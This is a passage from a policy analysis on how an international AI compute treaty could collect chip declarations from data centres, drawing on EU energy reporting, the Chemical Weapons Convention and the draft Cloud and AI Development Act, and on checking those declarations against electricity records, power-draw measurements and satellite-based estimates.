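The best argument for amending the energy form is that operators already know it. They have a contact, a login and a deadline, and a site without AI chips would only have to enter zero. A national government could move faster than the Commission by adding the question to its own form, as Germany has done with other requirements. An amended form might be all a state needed for a first agreement that required only national totals of chips.

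This route is less quick in practice. The Commission's consultants began work on the latest amendment in January 2025, and the Commission adopted it in September 2026. According to the European Commission, the process involved four workshops, two surveys and 14 interviews, even though nobody was proposing questions about national security. The form also goes to the landlord, who often cannot answer for the tenants.

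Companies might also report their energy use less candidly once the returns served security purposes. At present an operator has little to gain by understating its installed IT power. If a treaty authority used that figure to calculate the most chips a site could run, an operator with undeclared chips would have a reason to understate it. Honest operators might leave difficult entries blank on their lawyers' advice.

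The Dutch case is the best available evidence for this risk. Publication led large cloud companies to withhold their data, even though it threatened only commercial secrets. A treaty authority with inspectors might provoke a stronger reaction. If companies with a tenth of the reported capacity stopped filing, energy officials would lose data on about 370 MW, and the treaty authority would not receive those companies' chip declarations, which would be on the same form.

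On the other hand, a security law could bring audits and serious penalties, which the energy scheme mostly lacks, and the returns might improve in the long run. Germany, whose law included penalties, had the highest response rate in the first round. But an energy ministry would be risking an existing source of data for an uncertain improvement.

A linked register would reduce the risk. Chip owners, including tenants, would report to a compute authority under a law written for that purpose. The energy return would stay as it is, and both records would carry the same site code. A narrow clause in the energy law would let the compute authority see a few named entries, such as operator, location, installed IT power and IT energy. An inspector could still compare the chip inventory with energy data reported for another reason, which is the main advantage of those data. Operators would know about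 the link, so they would still be somewhat less candid.

A new regime with no continuing link to the energy scheme would protect that scheme best. The authority would copy the list of sites and contacts once, adopt terms such as "installed IT power", then collect everything itself. It could include military sites, cover clusters of any size and use one form across countries that have no energy register. This matters because the treaty's most important parties would probably be the United States and China. But the authority would have to gather its own electricity data or check declarations without them, and the copied list would immediately start to go out of date.

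### How states obtained declarations from chemical plants

The states that negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, faced a similar choice. Many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and dyes but can also be made into mustard gas. The convention therefore requires each state to declare private plants that handle listed chemicals above set amounts. The threshold is one tonne a year for thiodiglycol and 30 tonnes for phosgene, a common ingredient of plastics. States must also declare plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year of many unlisted organic chemicals.

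Governments already had registers of chemical plants before the Chemical Weapons Convention. The EU's Seveso rules of 1982 required companies to notify authorities of sites where a major accident could happen, and American factories had reported toxic releases to the Environmental Protection Agency since the late 1980s. Neither system replaced the convention's declarations, because the lists of chemicals and the thresholds were different. The convention also requires declarations of what a plant expects to produce next year, which is not needed for a pollution register.

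States instead passed new laws and issued new forms. The convention requires each state to name a national authority, which collects the companies' answers and sends a national declaration to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. For the more closely controlled chemicals, the declaration gives the plant site's name, operator and address. The new laws also settled who could see the answers. The American act of 1998 exempts companies' confidential information from public-records requests but allows the government to send it to the organisation. Article 5 of the European data-centre regulation contains no such permission.

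The American act also requires agencies to avoid duplicating reports under other laws as far as feasible, but in practice separate forms were still needed. States could, however, reuse common identifiers, such as registry numbers for chemical substances and customs codes for traded goods.

Using existing data as the declaration itself has worked less well. For years, exporting and importing states have declared different quantities for the same trade in listed chemicals. This seems to be partly because some governments take their figures from customs records while others ask the companies. A compute treaty would have the same problem if one state derived its chip count from energy reports and another physically counted its chips.

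The convention's deadline for first declarations, 30 days after joining, was too short for the United States. It joined in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing act until October 1998. The detailed rules followed at the end of 1999 and companies first filed in 2000, so the industrial part of the American declaration was about three years late. The draft AI treaty's 120-day deadline would be just as unrealistic for a state that waited until ratification to write its law.

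Military sites get no general exemption under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A state may make the most dangerous chemicals to test protective equipment, up to a total of one tonne, but it has to declare the laboratory and accept inspections there. A compute treaty could similarly allow military clusters while requiring states to declare them.

The comparison favours a separate law with its own forms. The compute authority would still have reason to use energy data, because power consumption is more informative about a room full of AI chips than about which chemicals a plant is making. The best course is probably to prepare a new regime before the treaty takes effect, start it with a copy of the site list, and add the link to energy returns once legislators have agreed on the sharing clause. The chip inventory would then not have to wait for changes to energy law.

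One agency could still run both schemes. Britain's national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention is part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, and it collects declarations under the Chemical Weapons Act, which has its own limits on disclosure. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security is the obvious choice, because it receives the chemical industry's declarations and wrote the 2024 proposal for quarterly reports on computing clusters. It based that proposal on the Defense Production Act, which allows surveys of industry for national-defence purposes, so a question about chips would fit its powers far better than the EIA's.

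### The Cloud and AI Development Act

In the EU, a bill now before legislators might be used to require some of the compute fields. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June, aims to triple the Union's data-centre capacity in five to seven years and reduce its dependence on foreign cloud companies. Its legal basis is the internal market and industrial competitiveness. Counting computing power fits that purpose better than it fits energy efficiency, though the treaty's security aims would still need a separate law.

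Article 15 comes closest to a compute register. It requires the Commission to monitor the compute capacity available in the Union, the demand for data-centre capacity and the gap between them. But it does not require operators to report anything, and the bill does not define compute capacity or give a unit for it. An annex on data flows lists who will send what to whom under other articles, but has no entry for Article 15.

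The Commission would probably turn to the energy database first. The bill would apply the "once-only" principle to this monitoring, under which authorities should reuse data they hold before asking companies again. It also takes its definition of a data-centre operator from the 2024 energy regulation, and requires member states to use the energy scheme's indicators when they set sustainability requirements in special zones for new data centres. The listed indicators appear to leave out the server-capacity entry. Monitoring on this basis would provide data on megawatts and floor space but not chip counts.

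Other articles would reach only some companies. Article 14 requires evidence only from developers that apply to have the Commission designate their data centre as a strategic project, and a company that wanted to avoid attention would not apply. Applicants must show that they meet at least two of five criteria, one of which is the use of chips designed or made in the EU. An application could easily include a list of planned chips, and the Commission can withdraw the status if the developer supplied false information that affected the decision.

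The bill gives national authorities strong investigative powers, including inspections and fines, but only for checking cloud services that seek recognition as sufficiently independent of foreign control. Jones Day's *EU Data Center Rules Combine Expansion Incentives with New Energy Obligations*, a law firm's briefing, says facilities hosting public-sector work at the higher levels may face requirements on ownership and control. These checks could help an official trace a cloud provider's parent company, but they would not produce an inventory of the provider's hardware. An AI developer that sells nothing to governments would also have no reason to seek recognition.

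The act's text is not final, so it could still become useful. European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing updated on 18 November, lists it as legislation in progress and reports that some stakeholders, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory. The trade association EUDCA (2026) has welcomed it as a step towards meeting Europe's need for compute. Companies that support a bill offering faster permits might be less supportive if it also required a count of their chips.

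Parliament or the Council could amend Article 15 to require whoever controls the chips to report the chip models and quantities at each site above a threshold in H100-equivalents. The bill already needs a common unit, since it requires the Union to match the AI computing resources that member states contribute to certain frontier projects. Legislators would also have to permit the sharing of this information with a treaty body, and leave serial numbers, customers' names and military clusters to national laws implementing the treaty.

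## Checking declarations against electricity records

The company that controls the chips will fill in the chip inventory, whichever law a government uses to collect it, so the authority needs a way to check the answers without recounting every chip. Electricity records help because the network company, not the chip owner, keeps many of them. An authority could use these records to look for undeclared data centres and to check whether a declared site uses more electricity than the chips it declared can account for.

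### From meters to inspections

The authority would begin by asking network companies for every customer above a certain annual consumption. If it wanted to find sites with at least 150 kW of IT power, a cut-off of 0.8 GWh would be reasonable, because a 150 kW site at half load and a PUE of 1.3 would use about 0.85 GWh a year. The list would also include many factories and hospitals. The authority could sort customers by how steady their load is, since data centres, unlike most commercial buildings, draw nearly the same power at night as during the day. This would only partly narrow the list, because cryptocurrency mines, cold stores, telephone exchanges and many factories also run around the clock, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out. An official could remove most of these by looking up what the customer does.

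Grid-connection agreements also belong on the list. A company normally signs one long before its building is full, so the owner of a site that has a 40 MW connection but uses only 2 MW is probably still fitting it out. The authority would learn of the site before most of the chips arrived.

The treaty authority would next match meters to declared sites. Ireland's statistics office already separates data-centre meters from the rest, but the authority could avoid much of this work by requiring every declared site to list its meter numbers. Any large meter that matched no declared site would need an explanation. Some declared sites would match no meter, perhaps because the landlord holds the account or the site generates its own power.

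Since many of the first European returns contained impossible numbers, the authority should check an operator's energy figures before using them. If an operator reports 60 GWh of IT energy and a PUE of 1.3, its total consumption should be 78 GWh. If the network meter recorded 95 GWh, at least one of the operator's figures is wrong. Once the figures agree, the authority can compare the IT energy with the declared chips.

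A large difference should lead to a letter and, if the answer is unconvincing, a visit. The comparison mainly helps the authority decide where to send its inspectors, who will always be scarce. Harack and colleagues think inspectors could check all the hardware in a data centre once, then return at random, after repairs, or for challenge inspections (visits to a particular site at another state's request). They do not think inspectors could repeatedly recount the millions of AI chips in use. They are more optimistic about access, because someone walking through a data centre would see little beyond the building's layout, the hardware and its connections.

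### A worked reconciliation

Suppose a site declares 4,000 H100s and reports 60 GWh of IT energy for the year. At 1.275 kW per chip, including its share of the server, the declared chips need 5,100 kW at full power. Over 8,760 hours that comes to about 45 GWh, so other equipment must have used at least 15 GWh.

That remainder is a steady load of about 1.75 MW. It could be some 4,400 ordinary servers drawing 400 W each, or roughly 1,400 more H100s running at full power all year. The energy figure fits both equally well, but a visitor could easily tell them apart because the H100s would fill only about 175 large servers.

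The result also depends heavily on what the official assumes about the declared chips. The 14% allowance in the table comes from Epoch AI's *Methodology* and covers IT equipment outside the AI servers, such as network switches. The 70% load is only illustrative. Each row assumes that any further H100s run under the same conditions as the declared ones.

| Assumption | Energy the declared chips explain | Energy left over | Further H100s it could run |
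|---|---|---|---|
| Servers at full power all year | 44.7 GWh | 15.3 GWh | about 1,370 |
| The same, plus 14% for other equipment | 50.9 GWh | 9.1 GWh | about 710 |
| Servers at 70% of full power on average | 31.3 GWh | 28.7 GWh | about 3,670 |

Under all three assumptions, the operator has something to explain, but the range is far too wide to support an accusation about a particular number of chips.

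The remaining 15.3 GWh would matter more if newer chips had used it. It could run about 570 of NVIDIA's Rubin chips all year at 3.06 kW each. For 8-bit calculations, these would have the computing power of about 5,000 H100s, more than the site declared in total.

A low energy figure is harder to interpret. If the site had reported 20 GWh, all 4,000 H100s might be there but often idle, or some of them might be missing. Idle chips use much less electricity than busy ones, and chips in a storeroom use none. The energy figure therefore sets an upper limit on what the site could have run during the year, but it can't confirm how many chips the site has. The authority still needs serial numbers, and an inspector to check a sample of them, to confirm the count.

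### Judging computation from power use

The ceiling is even looser for a treaty that limits training operations, because the authority has to know how much work the chips did. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) took measurements on NVIDIA's A100, the chip before the H100, and calculated how much undeclared work even a perfect energy meter could not rule out. In the worst case, it was 116% of the machine's full capacity for the declared type of calculation. The energy an operation uses varies widely with how the chip performs it, so the same energy total can reflect very different amounts of work.

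The 116% combines several worst cases that may never coincide, but the experiments reached 41%. When Kimpson and colleagues assumed that the inspecting side could also re-run the declared work and impose further restrictions, the figure fell to 5.9% in the strictest case.

Baker and colleagues proposed this kind of combination in 2025. Power meters would estimate the total amount of computing, and re-running samples would confirm the declared part. They note that a few standard electricity meters could measure a whole data centre's power use. The analyst would have to estimate and subtract the power used by cooling, ordinary processors and everything else, and each subtraction adds error. Measuring each chip separately would be more accurate, but might mean altering the servers and installing thousands of sensors.

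Very frequent power readings, unlike energy totals, can show the regular rhythm of a large training run. The chips alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, and the site's power use rises and falls as they do. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham looked for this rhythm in simulated data. With a meter that took at least two readings a second, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. They also found that evading the meter is possible but expensive.

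The new false-alarm rates are progress, since as recently as April 2026 Ansari wrote that no published study gave such rates for detecting training from power use. However, they come from a model of a data centre, not a real one, and other equipment with a similar cycle could also trigger the detector. Each observation lasts five minutes, so a 1% rate would mean about three false alarms a day at a single site unless inspectors combined many observations before acting. Inspectors would also need new meters, because a billing meter that records consumption every half-hour would miss the cycle.

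### Looking for undeclared sites

Electricity records can be less detailed when the authority is searching for undeclared data centres, because it only has to notice that a large user exists. Harack and colleagues think even coarse information about a country's power infrastructure could expose omissions from its declaration, although it would reveal very little about what the computers were doing.

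Scher and Thiergart are more doubtful. They calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and consider this too little to reveal a data centre. Several sites of that size could train a model together. They also expect a search for data centres to find mostly irrelevant buildings, citing a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data-centre power went to work other than AI (the share has surely fallen since). Some of those buildings house classified government networks, which states would be reluctant to open to inspectors. Even so, they recommend monitoring data-centre construction as well as chips.

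Electricity records are much better for checking companies than for checking governments, so the doubt about 6 MW sites is strongest when a foreign government is doing the checking. A national authority with access to billing records can list every customer of that size. In a large country the list might run to thousands of names, which would be tedious but possible to check. A rival state would have to get the list from that country's government, which would have good reason to leave names out if it was breaking the treaty.

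Koopmanschap and Barten also name cooperation from utilities as a condition, and examine how detection changes with a site's size. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW, which stands out in utility records but could as easily be a paper mill or one of the 137 large cryptocurrency mines the EIA has identified in the United States. A 1 MW load could also be a big hospital or hotel, and a 100 kW load could be any of millions of American businesses. They conclude that the available methods, mainly satellite images, mostly work down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents and become much less effective below that. They acknowledge that this limit rests on a single analysis of public data, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

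The conversion assumes H100s. With Rubin chips and 8-bit numbers, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need only about 3.5 MW of IT power, which is well within the range where detection becomes unreliable.

Satellite images and electricity records provide different evidence, so using both narrows the list of suspected sites more than using either alone. A building that looks like a warehouse in satellite images may have an unusual electricity bill, and a factory whose bill is normal for its size may have far too much cooling equipment on its roof.

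States may disagree about how much electricity data to share. Scher and colleagues regard it as less sensitive than most intelligence, but Harack and colleagues warn that detailed information about a power grid is strategically valuable. They suggest a secure system that would compare one state's grid data with another's estimates without showing either side the other's data, though a state might still use carefully chosen queries to learn more than the owner meant to reveal. Both views seem reasonable, since monthly bills from a few data centres are far less useful to an enemy than a map of every large electricity user in the country. A first agreement could limit sharing to declared sites and specific addresses that another party has asked about.

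### Estimates from satellite images and permits

Some outside observers manage without any meter data. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced a public database that tracks large AI data centres through satellite images, permits and other open sources. Its researchers look for buildings with large cooling units outside or on the roof, rows of back-up generators and a substation nearby. They then estimate the site's IT power from the cooling equipment:

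IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. The number of chips is then the IT power divided by the power per chip, with an allowance for the other equipment.

An image of one building on Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, showed seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW from these, and the water flow stated in a permit implied almost exactly the same figure.

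Most estimates are less precise. Where Epoch AI could check the model against another figure, such as one based on a known number of chips, the model's result was between 77% and 118% of that figure. This range probably overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI tuned the model on the same reference data. Its further analysis suggests that 80% of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and manufacturers' specifications would allow errors of up to a factor of two.

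Mistaking the type of cooling can cause larger errors. The model for cooling towers estimated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, which is impossible for a building of that size. The error arose because the site used a different kind of cooling equipment. Comparing several independent sources makes such mistakes easier to catch. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave between 139 and 190 MW of total power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

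Converting power to chips adds further error because Epoch AI usually has to infer the chip model from what the company was buying about three months earlier. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* shows how much the chip model can affect the compute estimate. It estimates 237 MW of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents for the whole site, and projects 395 MW and 904,000 H100-equivalents for the third quarter of 2028. Power would rise by two-thirds, while computing power would become four and a half times as large. The entry lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as speculative, so even a good estimate may not identify the compute operator.

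An error of up to a factor of 1.4 in either direction in the power figure alone would put the Omaha site between 142,000 and 279,000 H100-equivalents. An estimate that broad might expose an undeclared building, but it would not help find 10,000 chips missing from a declaration.

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Coverage is weakest for sites below 100 MW, buildings without obvious outdoor cooling, and places where authorities do not publish permits. Most of the listed sites are in the United States, so a treaty body would probably know least about the countries with the fewest public records.

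Trackers can also disagree about the same site. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* reports that Epoch AI expected Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, to be the first to reach 1 GW, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. It is hard to find out why, because SemiAnalysis sells its model privately. Epoch AI publishes its method, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says it does not explain in detail how to read the satellite images. To question a state's declaration on this kind of evidence, a treaty body would need a method that the state's own analysts could repeat.

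### Records that would fill the gaps

Where a site generates its own electricity, air-quality permits can partly make up for the missing meter readings, because they normally list the site's gas turbines and back-up generators with their capacity. The gas supplier's delivery records show how long the turbines ran, which the permits do not. At 35% efficiency, generating 60 GWh of electricity takes about 170 GWh of gas, which the supplier would have billed. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors should confirm that meters cover every generator and power cable, and compare the readings with the size of the cooling and electrical equipment.

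In mixed-use buildings, as in the worked example, nobody can tell from a single total which machines used the remaining 15 GWh. Separate meters for each hall or tenant would narrow down the possibilities, and the rack-level readings that the EU's July draft requires would narrow them further. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, states would avoid housing AI chips alongside unrelated computers, partly to make the chips' use easier to verify. A large remainder would then have few innocent explanations. But companies often mix the two today, and Scher and colleagues accept that separating them might cause more trouble than monitoring mixed sites. Building plans are a cheaper aid. Nuclear inspectors check a plant's design during construction, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centres.

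Electricity records are least useful for small sites. Training BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kWh a day, according to Ansari. That is an average of 150 kW, less than a third of the European reporting threshold and similar to the demand of a mid-sized commercial building. For sites of this size, the authority would have to rely on chip makers' sales records, company-wide chip totals and reports from employees. It could use electricity data only to check an address already supplied by one of these sources.

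Yearly totals can hide a short burst of activity. If 1,000 undeclared H100s ran at full power for 30 days at the site in the example, they would add about 0.9 GWh, or 1.5% of the year's 60 GWh. At 40% utilisation, they would just exceed the draft treaty's ban limit of 10²⁴ operations. Monthly readings at this site average 5 GWh, so the same chips would raise a month's reading by almost a fifth. Network companies usually have at least monthly readings for large customers, so the authority would need only the legal right to see them.
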